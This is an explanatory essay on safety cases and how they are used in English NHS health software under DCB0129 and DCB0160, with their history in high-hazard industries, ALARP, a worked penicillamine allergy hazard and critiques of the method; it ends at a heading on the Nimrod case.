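# Safety cases in healthcare: how they are used and whether they change decisions

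## What a safety case is and where it came from

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The system may be a nuclear reactor, an oil platform, a railway or the software hospital doctors use to prescribe drugs. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and someone else, typically a regulator or an independent assessor, examines and challenges it. British high-hazard industries have used safety cases for decades. The National Health Service (NHS) in England adopted them for its computer systems in the years after 2004, and people elsewhere in healthcare have tried them since. American medical device regulators use a related term, "assurance case", which covers the same kind of argument for any important property, such as security or reliability.

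The hope is that having to argue for safety in writing will lead an organisation to find problems it would otherwise have missed, and to act on them. Whether this happens in healthcare is still a fairly open question.

### Claim, argument, evidence and context

Most later accounts of safety cases, including *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), borrow the UK Ministry of Defence's definition. It requires a safety case's argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for one application in one context. Sujan and colleagues add that the argument normally has to show that its authors have identified the system's risks, that suitable controls are in place, and that someone is checking whether the controls keep working.

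A safety case has four parts. The claim is the assertion the case is meant to support. The evidence is the tests, analyses and records used to support it. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the context is the conditions under which the claim holds. Organisations tend to have plenty of evidence but little argument. In *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices*, a talk from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Weinstock (2011) points out that evidence is not enough without an explanation of its significance. Test reports become a safety case only when someone explains why those tests, on that equipment, bear on what happens to a patient.

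The following example is invented. A hospital wants nurses on one ward to check blood bags against patients' wristbands with a barcode scanner.

| Part | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Checking blood by barcode on Ward 7 is acceptably safe |
| Context | Adult patients; planned transfusions only; every patient wears a printed wristband |
| Argument | A patient could receive the wrong blood if the scanner passes a mismatched bag, or if the scanner is out of use and staff make a mistake by hand. The top claim holds if both hazards are under control |
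| Sub-claim 1 | The scanner rejects a bag meant for another patient |
| Evidence for 1 | A ward test with 200 deliberate mismatches, all of which the scanner rejected |
| Sub-claim 2 | Staff match blood to patients reliably when the scanner is out of use |
| Evidence for 2 | Records of six unannounced drills; rotas with two trained nurses on every shift |

With the case in this form, a sceptical reader can see which parts to question. A scanner that lets through as many as 1.5% of mismatches would still reject 200 out of 200 about one time in twenty. If a clerk prints the wrong name on a wristband, the bag and wristband will match and the patient will still get the wrong blood, and neither sub-claim addresses that hazard. The stated context also means the hospital can't apply the conclusion to its emergency department, where patients arrive without wristbands.

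Two notations help authors to draw such arguments. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses a different type of box for each kind of element, so a reader can follow the claims as they divide into sub-claims and end in evidence, and can also see the strategy behind each division, the assumptions and the context. In Weinstock's example, an infusion pump has to warn the nurse before its battery runs out. One context box explains that a late warning leaves no time to plug the pump in, that an early one may be ignored, and that what counts as late or early depends on the ward. Such conditions are easily lost in a long prose report. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is simpler and has only the three kinds of element in its name. The Clinical Services Journal's *Preventing avoidable harm* (2013), an account for hospital managers, treats the two as alternatives for a hospital's safety case. Authors can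 also set out the same structure in numbered sections, without either notation. A diagram makes a missing step easier to spot, but it does not improve the tests used as evidence.

### How safe is "acceptably safe"?

British industries answer this with a legal test, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case brought by the widow of a Mr Edwards, who died when a section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed on him. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The court held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

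The burden therefore falls on whoever runs the hazard. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, stresses in its staff guidance, *ALARP "at a glance"*, that this differs from balancing costs against benefits. The presumption is that the duty-holder (the organisation with the legal duty) will adopt the measure. In HSE's extreme examples, spending a million pounds to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

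ALARP is part of a scheme that divides risk into three regions. HSE first drew up the scheme for nuclear power stations, then generalised it in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. In the top region, risk is unacceptable and an activity may not continue whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. As a guideline, HSE sets the lower limit of this region at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. In the bottom region, below about 1 in a million a year, risk is "broadly acceptable". In the tolerable region between them, people put up with a risk for the sake of some benefit, provided that the risk is ALARP.

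Sujan and colleagues describe the bottom region as one where no further action is necessary. HSE's text is a little stricter, saying that inspectors would not usually press for more but a duty-holder must still take any reasonably practicable measure. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most disputes are therefore about the middle region and what "gross" means there. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three-region framework (HSE, 2025).

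The draft UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), from the association of British pipeline operators, puts the test as a formula. A duty-holder may decline a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > DF

where DF is the "disproportion factor". There is no official value for DF. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis HSE declines to give an algorithm and reports rules of thumb from its nuclear division: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

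Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten workers. Over the plant's remaining 20 years, that comes to 0.02 expected deaths (10 × 20 ÷ 10,000). If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, a device that removes the hazard is worth £40,000. At a price of £100,000, or 2.5 times its value, the device would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, with a factor of 3 for workers, the company has to fit it because it costs less than three times its value. At £140,000 the ratio is 3.5, and the company has an arguable case for declining. If the same hazard were a high risk to the neighbours, with a factor of 10, the company would have to fit the device even at that price.

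The result is less certain than it looks because the 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate. HSE does not accept a calculation like this as the only basis for a decision, or as a reason to do less than established good practice, which is enough to decide most ALARP cases. Some critics object to the principle itself because they think it means accepting preventable accidents. They see this in British Rail's decision not to fit automatic train protection across its network after an analysis found that the costs far outweighed the benefits. HSE says that ALARP does not mean zero risk, and that the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity.

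### Goals instead of prescribed measures

A test like ALARP suits goal-based regulation, which sets an aim and lets the firm decide how to meet it. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an official in Australia's offshore safety section, contrasts this with prescriptive regulation, which names the measure a firm must take so that an inspector can see whether the firm took it. The paper compares two British rules on machinery. The Power Press Regulations 1965 were prescriptive and forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 was goal-based and required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", leaving the firm to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

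Prescriptive rules have a respectable record. Wilkinson notes that many people credited the power press rules, along with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. Such rules work less well for complicated or fast-changing technology, where the rule-writer knows less than the operator and a firm can comply with every clause without understanding its own risks. Goal-based rules leave room for new designs, but the regulator can no longer use a checklist to tell whether a firm has complied. In a safety case, the operator instead explains how it has met the goal, and the regulator judges the explanation.

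In practice, regimes mix the two styles. Wilkinson points out in a later review of a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that Britain's offshore rules did so deliberately. An accepted safety case is also partly prescriptive. In the offshore regime that Wilkinson's 2002 paper describes, the operator writes its own rules, but once the regulator has accepted them, it is an offence to run the installation any other way.

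### From Windscale to the armed forces

The nuclear industry was the first to require safety cases. A fire at the Windscale reactor site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced site licensing and required a safety case. The safety case could also play an important part in a public decision. In 1983 the government set up an inquiry into whether Britain should build an American design of pressurised water reactor, and the inquiry worked largely from the pre-construction safety case and took almost two years. A safety case is still a condition of the licence. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, says condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

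Chemical plants came next, after disasters of their own. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people on the site and led HSE to convene an expert committee on major hazards. The chemical release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers with dangerous stocks of chemicals had to write "safety reports", which were safety cases under another name. The offshore oil industry remained outside these rules until the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea platform and killed 167 men.

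Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. On the day his report was published, the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had found senior managers at the operator, Occidental, too easily satisfied that the platform was safe (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited regularly, found deficiencies and even prosecuted the company successfully, but the system gave too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that every operator should submit a safety case for each installation, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The government agreed, and the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's evaluation of them.

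Cullen held that a company should carry out the assessment primarily to assure itself that its operations were safe, and "only secondarily" to demonstrate this to the regulator. Wendes (1992), in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*, quotes the passage and then admits that the order was hard to keep. Wendes was an engineer at BP, which was then assessing 28 installations at once, at a cost of several million pounds and with some 40 people working full time at the peak. The team kept trying to guess what the regulator would eventually want, and the guesses shaped the work. Wendes also worried that risk figures could look so authoritative that readers would forget the assumptions under them. Eleven years later, Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, reversed Cullen's order by describing demonstration to the regulator as the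 safety case's "prime purpose".

Railways adopted safety cases partly for organisational reasons. The King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988 had already changed how railway managers assessed risk. Privatisation then divided the network among many companies, and the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 were meant to maintain safety across them. The company in charge of the track reviewed and approved the safety cases of the companies that ran trains on it. In defence, the second issue of Defence Standard 00-56, published in 1996, made the safety case an essential part of buying military systems. The Ministry of Defence later wrote the requirement into its internal rules for ships, land systems and aircraft. One of those aircraft, an RAF Nimrod, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 in a fire that Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The loss became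 the best-known argument against the way people wrote safety cases.

### How the idea reached healthcare

Healthcare imported the method from defence and industry. In the early 2000s the government was running the National Programme for IT, a very large scheme to computerise the English NHS. The Deputy Chief Medical Officer commissioned a report on how the programme dealt with patient safety, which the National Patient Safety Agency published in 2004. According to Sujan and colleagues' summary of the report, safety was not a driver of the programme, which had no formal risk assessment or formal system for managing clinical safety and did not approach safety in the structured way that other safety-critical industries would.

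In response, the NHS programme's staff took ideas from Defence Standard 00-56 and from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The NHS body responsible for health IT brought in safety engineers from other industries to set up the new requirement and teach it. This led to two standards, now called DCB0129, for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160, for the organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety case. According to Sujan and colleagues, that body was still the only healthcare regulator in the UK to require one in 2016. By then, the Food and Drug Administration in the United States had begun to ask for assurance cases for infusion pumps.

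An engineer who claims that an oil platform is "acceptably safe" can draw on the principle of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and decades of argument about it. Sujan and colleagues found no comparable shared idea of acceptable risk in healthcare. Hospitals kept risk registers but did not normally have to show that they had reduced a risk to any particular level, and improvement teams decided for themselves which risks to tackle and how far to go. A hospital could therefore produce a safety case without an agreed standard for judging its top claim.

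### What a safety case is for

Organisations put these documents to at least three different uses, and each would change a different person's decision.

A safety case can serve as a licence to operate, as it does in the nuclear and offshore industries. The regulator then decides whether the activity can start or continue. This works only if the regulator has the legal powers, staff and expertise to challenge what the operator has written, and if the document describes the plant accurately. Wilkinson reports that some well-run installations submitted poor cases, and that some poor installations submitted cases that made conditions look better than they were.

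A safety case can also be an internal management tool, which was Cullen's main intention. Used this way, it should change the minds of the operator's own engineers and managers while it is still being written. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit arises at this stage. One offshore operator, anticipating the new regulations, moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, a length based on the predicted effects of a pipe failure on the main complex. Another found long runs of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. These are substantial decisions, but they are success stories chosen by an official who believed in the system, and he gives no count of the operators who wrote a safety case and changed nothing.

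The third, more modest use of a safety case is as an account of known risks. Its writers list what could go wrong, what they do about it and what risk remains, without claiming that the result is safe enough. Sujan and colleagues think this suits hospitals better, at least in the short term, because hospitals have no agreed threshold for what is safe enough. The reader might be a ward team choosing what to fix first, or a board deciding where to spend money. But an inspector could hold a written record of unsolved risks against the hospital, and Sujan and colleagues accept that providers would need regulators to assure them that candour would not count against them.

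## How a clinical safety case is put together in the English NHS

The NHS has two standards for software safety cases, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy and use their systems. Both date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The steps are much the same under each. The manufacturer or deploying organisation plans the work, records hazards in a log, scores them, adds controls, scores the remaining risk and writes up the result as a clinical safety case report. A trained clinician, the clinical safety officer (CSO), oversees the process.

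### One product, many safety cases

A manufacturer writes one DCB0129 safety case for its product. The manufacturer can test whether the software calculates a dose correctly, but it can't know that a particular ward has two working computers for thirty patients, or that a hospital plans to keep some of its prescribing on paper. So every organisation that deploys the product has to write its own DCB0160 safety case, covering its staff, training, workflow and links to other systems.

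Small organisations have this duty too. According to NHS England's guide for practices, *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a GP practice without the expertise can ask its commissioning organisation or local network of practices for advice. The practice remains responsible. National teams assessed some triage systems during the COVID-19 pandemic, but each practice that used one still had to understand the risks and work out how to run it safely.

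The hospital needs the manufacturer's report to do its own work properly. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that manufacturers must share it and that hospitals have a right to ask for it. The report sets out the risks the manufacturer found, the controls it built into the software and any "transferred" controls, which it leaves to the hospital. A manufacturer might, for instance, rely on the hospital to train every prescriber before giving them a password, and the hospital won't know to do this unless someone there reads that part of the report.

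ISO 14971, an international standard for medical device makers, lets them keep their risk files private as long as they disclose the residual risks in the manual, instructions or labelling. An English hospital is therefore entitled to see more of the safety reasoning for its prescribing software than for the software in its insulin pumps.

Some suppliers also draft part of the hospital's document. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* has blanks for the hospital's name and for a link to its hazard log, which the hospital adapts from the company's own. This saves a small team a lot of work, but it also means that hospital staff see the company's view of the risks before forming their own. They may not be well placed to challenge it. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigators, found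 that some trusts lacked the resources and expertise to check how manufacturers had interpreted the device rules, or to be sure of their own compliance with the standards.

### Scope, plan and hazard workshop

The first step is to decide what the safety case covers. The standards deal only with harm to patients, whereas ISO 14971 also covers harm to the people using a device. According to Shahidipour, the standards apply to medical software such as a drug interaction checker that forms part of a hospital's prescribing system, but not to software embedded in a physical device, such as an X-ray machine, or to standalone medical device software, even if the NHS uses it.

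Trusts then set their own limits on what the process covers. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) excludes systems that do not directly affect the care of individual patients, and refers security and privacy problems to other departments. But a cyber-attack that takes down a prescribing system can harm patients just as a software bug can, so some security problems are also clinical safety problems.

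The next step is the clinical risk management plan, which names the people who will work on the project. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, they use the criteria for acceptable risk already set out in the trust's procedure. Otherwise, a project team with a launch date to meet would decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

The team then looks for hazards, usually in a workshop with clinicians, technical staff and people who know the daily work. It can choose from several methods. In a structured "what if" exercise, the group works through prompts such as "what if the network fails during the drug round?" In functional failure analysis, the group considers what would happen if each function of the software were missing, late or wrong. With a fishbone diagram, the group starts from a bad outcome and works back to its possible causes.

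The later steps depend on how well the group describes the hazards it finds. White (2019), in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, argues that people in the field do not understand the concept of a hazard well and rarely describe one in terms of what could happen to a patient. The admission is notable because the official entry for DCB0129 lists White as its business lead. For example, "User selects wrong item from list" describes a typical software fault but does not help a clinician judge how bad the result could be. White proposes a simple sentence structure that places the fault in a patient's care and ends with a credible harm. Clinical safety officers and others who tried it in reviews, workshops and a hospital pilot found it practical for describing hazards, but this does not show whether it reduced harm to patients.

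### The hazard log and the risk matrix

The hazard log is the working document that supports the safety case. It records each hazard's possible effect on a patient, the controls and the final assessment of risk. The team chooses a severity and a likelihood for each hazard, then reads its rating, from 1 to 5, off a matrix. The matrix below comes from the hazard log of UK Core, a set of shared specifications for exchanging health records between computer systems. Severity runs down the side and likelihood across the top.

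| Severity | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The number of patients counts as well as the injury. One death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". A severe injury to one patient who should recover soon is "considerable", and the same injury to several patients is "major". The ratings then tell the team what to do:

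| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The team must eliminate the hazard or control it until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Undesirable; acceptable only when further reduction is impractical |
| 2 | Acceptable where further reduction would cost more than it is worth |
| 1 | Acceptable, with no further action |

The safety case report for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* uses the same definitions of severity and likelihood, and almost identical wording for the ratings.

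The rule for a rating of 2 is weaker than ALARP because the team may stop reducing the risk once the cost exceeds the benefit, even if the cost is not grossly disproportionate.

Likelihood is defined even more loosely. "Medium" means "possible", and "low" means that the event could occur "but in the great majority of occasions will not". Neither definition includes a number or a unit, such as per prescription, per patient or per year. HSE's limits for industry, by contrast, are yearly chances of death. Two careful teams could easily give the same hazard different scores, as the following case shows.

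### A real hazard: penicillin and penicillamine

In November 2025 NHS England issued a national alert because staff had been recording patients' penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that doctors use for severe rheumatoid arthritis and Wilson's disease. A patient with such a record could receive an antibiotic in the penicillin group and have a fatal reaction.

NHS England's *Harm from incorrect recording of a penicillin allergy as a penicillamine allergy* (2025) attributes the error to the way software presents allergies. Some systems let staff search by drug name, but penicillin is a group of drugs, so typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. Other systems list drugs and groups alphabetically, so penicillamine appears above penicillin. No single product is to blame, and much depends on how each organisation has set up its system.

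NHS England searched national incident databases for 2021 to 2023 and found 315 relevant reports. In one, a nursing home patient with a known penicillin allergy received penicillin for an infection and died. The GP record listed the allergy as penicillamine. Reporters classed all the other incidents as low or no harm, which NHS England attributes to staff spotting the mistake in time. The true number of wrong entries is probably much higher, since early enquiries found far more recorded penicillamine allergies than real cases would explain.

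A hospital might enter the hazard in its log as follows. The causes and controls come from the alert, and the scores are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with a known penicillin allergy receives a penicillin-based antibiotic and has a fatal allergic reaction, because the record shows a penicillamine allergy |
| Causes | A search for "penicill" finds only penicillamine; penicillamine comes above penicillin in the list; a wrong entry arrives from another organisation's records |
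| Existing control | Staff notice the unlikely allergy and question it |
| Initial rating (illustrative) | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| New controls for the manufacturer | A warning when someone selects penicillamine; better search terms |
| New controls for the hospital | Installing the upgrade; checking allergies at admission and discharge; staff training; regular reports on recorded penicillamine allergies |
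| Residual rating (illustrative) | Major severity, low likelihood: 3 |

The new controls have made the harm less likely, but the rating is still 3 because the matrix assigns a 3 to a single death at both medium and low likelihood. Someone who read only the ratings would think the controls had achieved nothing. To lower the rating to 2, the hospital would have to show that the likelihood was "negligible or nearly negligible", which is hard to claim when it is relying on a warning that a busy doctor can click past.

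Other scores would be just as easy to defend. Only one of the 315 reported incidents was fatal, so a team that scored the chance of a death, rather than the chance of a wrong entry, might choose "very low" from the start and arrive at 2. The hospital could then leave the menu alone if a fix seemed too expensive. Another team with the same facts might reason that the menu could kill more than one patient and call the severity catastrophic. At low likelihood that gives a 4, which makes further control mandatory.

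Controls can also create hazards. The quickest fix would be to change every penicillamine allergy in the database to a penicillin allergy, but NHS England warns against doing this without clinical review, because a few patients are allergic to penicillamine and others are only intolerant of penicillin, with symptoms such as nausea. About 6% of people already have a penicillin allergy on their records, and up to 90–95% of those entries are thought to be wrong. Patients with the label receive other antibiotics, which can mean less effective treatment of serious infections, longer hospital stays and more antimicrobial resistance. A complete hazard log would therefore include false penicillin allergies.

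No single organisation can control the whole problem either, because a hospital that corrects every entry in its own system can still receive a new wrong one from a GP practice. NHS England discussed a change at source with First Databank and the team behind the NHS's dictionary of medicines, but found that local set-ups limited what this could do and that some risk would remain. It therefore told organisations to form working groups across each area, search their records and have clinicians review what they found.

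Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes ICB's *Penicillamine allergy updated memo 2026* (2026) includes instructions for GP practices to turn on "Tall Man" lettering, which capitalises the parts of similar drug names that differ. It also recommends repeating the search periodically.

Seven months before the national alert, Frimley ICB (2025), another of the NHS boards that plan local services, told staff that people often chose penicillamine from drop-down menus by mistake and that this had happened in several trusts. Some hospitals may already have recorded the error in their hazard logs, but NHS England's alert did not mention hazard logs, safety cases or either standard. A deadline of 20 November 2026 and possible regulatory action by the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, pressed organisations to act. On this evidence, incident reports led to the national response,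 and there is no sign that any safety case did.

### From the log to a decision

The clinical safety case report puts the log into a form a manager can read. It summarises the safety case, which NHS England defines in nearly the same words as the Ministry of Defence. Lay (2024), a nurse and clinical safety officer, quotes official guidance that the report should communicate the case to end users, top management and, where appropriate, regulators.

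A published example, NHS Digital and PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018) for a standard on children's health records, follows the order of the work, with sections on hazard identification, risk evaluation, risk control, the hazard log and approval, and a short safety statement near the end. No section is devoted to arguing that the controls, taken together, make the product safe enough. White describes the standards as "hazard centric". An author could complete every step and still produce a list of managed hazards with very little reasoning to connect them.

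Someone then has to accept the residual risk. The CSO must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, the CSO reviews and approves the documents, reports any unacceptable hazard and recommends whether the system should go live or stay in service. Top management makes the decision and is accountable for it. To protect the CSO's objectivity, the trust gives them no delivery targets that could conflict with the role, so they should have no reason to play down the risk.

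The separation is less complete at senior level. The trust has appointed its chief clinical information officer and deputy chief information officer to act as top management for clinical risk. The chief clinical information officer also belongs to the team that carries out the assessment, so may help produce it before deciding whether to accept its conclusion. A separate governance group provides a partial safeguard by approving or rejecting safety cases where the risk remains high after mitigation.

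The trust's rules for accepting risk are fairly permissive, and no risk score is enough on its own to stop a launch. Low and moderate residual risks are acceptable as they stand. A significant risk is acceptable if the team has evidence that it is as low as reasonably practicable. In exceptional cases, even a high or very high risk can be acceptable if the clinical benefits justify it. If they don't, the team must add controls before the project can go ahead. The exception is sound because delay leaves patients with the risks of the old system, which may be paper charts and illegible handwriting.

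The organisation mostly judges its own work in this process. The exception is products on the NHS Buying Catalogue, a national list from which GP practices and others buy software. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a requirement in effect since July 2026, a national clinical safety group reviews the manufacturer's plan, report and log, and may ask to watch the product in use, before it issues a "Clinical Authority to Release". A supplier without a CSO cannot pass. This authority is close to the licence that a nuclear operator needs, but it covers the product and not how a particular practice will use it.

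### Keeping the safety case up to date

The safety case is supposed to last as long as the system does. After launch, the CSO at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys monitors incidents and concerns and oversees changes to the documents. The trust's procedure covers changes by the supplier or the trust and the retirement of old systems. The trust's change group checks for an approved safety case before a pilot or deployment, although the wording also allows one that staff have only "considered" or "commenced".

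At UK Core, the CSO has to approve each new version of the hazard log. Under Concentric Health's template, a multidisciplinary team reviews the hazards at least once a year. When an incident has implications outside a GP practice, the practice should report it to the manufacturer, the commissioner and the national reporting system.

Because the manufacturer and the hospitals keep separate documents, they have to tell each other about changes and problems. If a manufacturer changes the allergy search in an upgrade, every hospital that installs the upgrade needs to review its own log. If one hospital finds that doctors are dismissing the new penicillamine warning, the manufacturer needs to know, because its DCB0129 case relies on that warning in every hospital.

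### What the law requires

DCB0129 and DCB0160 are information standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The section originally required health and care bodies to "have regard to" such standards. In English law this generally means that a body must take a standard seriously but may depart from it for a good reason.

Parliament has since strengthened the section twice. An amendment in force since 7 July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply". Another, in force since 5 February 2026, made it possible to extend the duty to IT providers. However, NHS England states that health and care bodies must still only "have regard to" the two standards as they stand, and that future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official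 entry for DCB0129.

Many accounts omit these distinctions and call the standards legal requirements. HSSIB describes them as "legally mandated", and NHS England itself tells GP practices that compliance is "mandatory under the Act". NHS guidance for developers goes further, warning that a technology that cannot meet DCB0129 cannot go on the market.

The firmer obligations come from contracts. HSSIB notes that the NHS Standard Contract requires both standards, and suppliers need to meet DCB0129 to sell through the Buying Catalogue. A hospital that considered DCB0160 carefully and departed from it for a good reason might therefore satisfy the Act but still breach its contract.

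## Arguments for and against safety cases, and experiments that test them

### How a safety case is supposed to help

Anyone who approves a safety-critical system relies on an argument, even if nobody has written it down. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, points out in his slides *Safety Cases for Certification* that standards usually specify only the evidence a developer must produce. They leave out the claims the evidence is meant to support and the reasoning that connects the two. His example is MC/DC, a measure of test coverage for software. A developer can meet the required figure without knowing whether it is meant to show that the testing was good or that the requirements were good.

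*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes the discussions of a standards committee as building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, though the committee generally doesn't record it. This does little harm while each new system resembles the last, but when one doesn't, nobody outside the committee can tell which requirements still make sense.

Writing out the reasoning in a safety case should first help the author find weak steps and later let a reviewer challenge them, as long as someone wants to find them. For example, a hospital might list "staff training" as a control against the penicillamine error described above. To justify that entry, the author has to explain why training would stop a hurried nurse from choosing the only drug that the search box offers. The author may find no good explanation and ask the manufacturer to change the search.

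### Looking for support instead of flaws

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson of MIT uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection follows from that definition, because people given the job of showing that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in ways that support what one already believes.

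Leveson (2014) restated the objection in *NYTimes*, part of a debate on an engineers' mailing list prompted by a newspaper article. She writes that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect and that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She therefore expects prescriptive rules based on past experience to work better. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

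The bias can also affect an engineer filling in a hazard log or an inspector using a checklist. The disagreement is about whether an explicit argument makes it worse. A fluent argument might make a reviewer less critical, or it might show them which claims to challenge. In *Fwd*, a follow-up message, Rae (2014), a safety researcher at the University of York, lists the points at issue in the debate and calls this one a scientific disagreement. Most of the others depended on what each person meant by "safety case".

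Wilkinson, the former offshore regulator, accepts that Leveson is right about bias, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. This answers her objection well for oil platforms but poorly for English hospitals, which mostly approve their own safety cases for their own software.

### Who can judge the argument?

Even a regulator that wants to challenge a safety case needs capable staff and some idea of what an acceptable case looks like. Two critiques published in 2011, one by the American law professor Rena Steinzor and the other by the software engineer Alan Wassyng and colleagues, argued that acceptance criteria are vague and that regulators have too few staff to judge arguments that each company designs for itself.

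Leveson illustrates the staffing problem with figures for offshore inspectors. When she wrote, Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. Norway had roughly 100 people on compliance and audit work for 105 installations, all with a master's degree or equivalent training. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She thought American agencies could never hire on the British or Norwegian scale, and that a safety case regime there would end up providing no real oversight.

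She worries about expertise as much as numbers. A regulator would need to understand every type of analysis a company might choose to submit. She recalls a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to follow, so they accepted calculations of the probability of failure instead. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable if they didn't understand the designs, and he had no answer.

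Some of this applies to any kind of regulation. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, studied how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft in the United States, which Leveson treats as a success of prescriptive regulation. The FAA delegates much of the technical assessment to manufacturers, because their engineers have practical knowledge that its own staff lack. Downer argues that the agency ends up mainly judging whether it can trust people, rather than whether the technology works. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who took part in the mailing-list debate, went further and counted the FAA's certification documents as a safety case. He noted that the regulator and the manufacturer negotiated the goals for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, and that the manufacturer could choose its evidence.

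Ladkin also objected that safety cases are less free-form than their critics suppose. British regulations for offshore installations and railways set out in detail what a safety case must contain. This answers only part of the complaint, because an inspector can use a list of required contents to check whether a chapter is missing, but not to judge whether the argument in it is good enough.

The two sides also disagree about why companies want safety cases. After her paper came out, Leveson heard from government employees, company lawyers and engineers, and concluded that some American companies wanted safety cases to avoid the strict procedures they had to follow. Wilkinson replies that complying with the offshore regime was neither cheap nor easy. Both may be right, since companies' reasons presumably depend on how closely they expect others to read the safety case.

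None of these replies provides healthcare with people qualified to assess a safety case. Sujan and colleagues warn that inexperience among companies and regulators can lead to safety cases that are too complex, lack focus and exist mainly to satisfy the rules. Hospitals would start from a weaker position than the industries Sujan and colleagues reviewed, because healthcare's methods of managing safety are arguably less mature.

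### When the document replaces the thinking

Another complaint is that writing about safety takes time and attention away from improving it. MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time on elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

Lord Cullen heard similar evidence when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, about a decade after Piper Alpha. Haddon-Cave (2017) reports some of it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. A senior railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than an outsider's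 because they had worked inside the system.

Haddon-Cave recommends a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a York researcher who helped to develop Goal Structuring Notation. One is the "apologetic" safety case, written after the design is fixed, when a redesign would cost too much and the author has to explain why each defect is acceptable. Another is to write "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" in a box and refer the reader to the hazard log, even though the log supports that claim much less clearly. The NHS procedure could easily lead to this second mistake.

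### The Nimrod safety case

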